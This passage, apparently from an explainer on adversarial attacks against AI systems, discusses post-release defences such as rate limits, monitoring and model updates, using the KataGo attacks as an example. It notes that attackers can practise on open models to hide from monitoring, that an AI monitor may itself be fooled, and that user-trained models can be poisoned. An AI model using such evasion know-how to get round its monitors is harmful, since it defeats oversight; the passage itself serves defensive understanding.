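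Developers can also make an attacker's task harder after release. The attacks on KataGo relied on unlimited games against a frozen copy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit the number of requests, watch for repeated attempts and update the model when an attack appears. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who can make 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed, but someone blocked after 20 has only a 2% chance. This protection is weaker if one person can open many accounts, or if a single success can cause serious harm.

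An attacker can also practise on other systems, so the company might see only the last few attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* examines attacks developed on small open models and then used against closed ones, and some of the methods that beat KataGo also worked on other Go programs. The company's monitoring system may itself be an AI model with exploitable errors, although an attacker would then have to fool both systems at once.

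Updating a model prevents attackers from relying on it staying the same. In Go, training against a known attack took far less computation than finding the next one, so quick repairs can be worthwhile even if they never remove every weakness. But a later update might make the model lose an earlier defence. If the model learns directly from users, an attacker can also influence its training data, as the FAR.AI essay warns.

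None of this protects a model whose weights anyone can download. Even if its developer publishes a safer version, attackers can keep the old one and try to break it as often as they like, as they could with KataGo.
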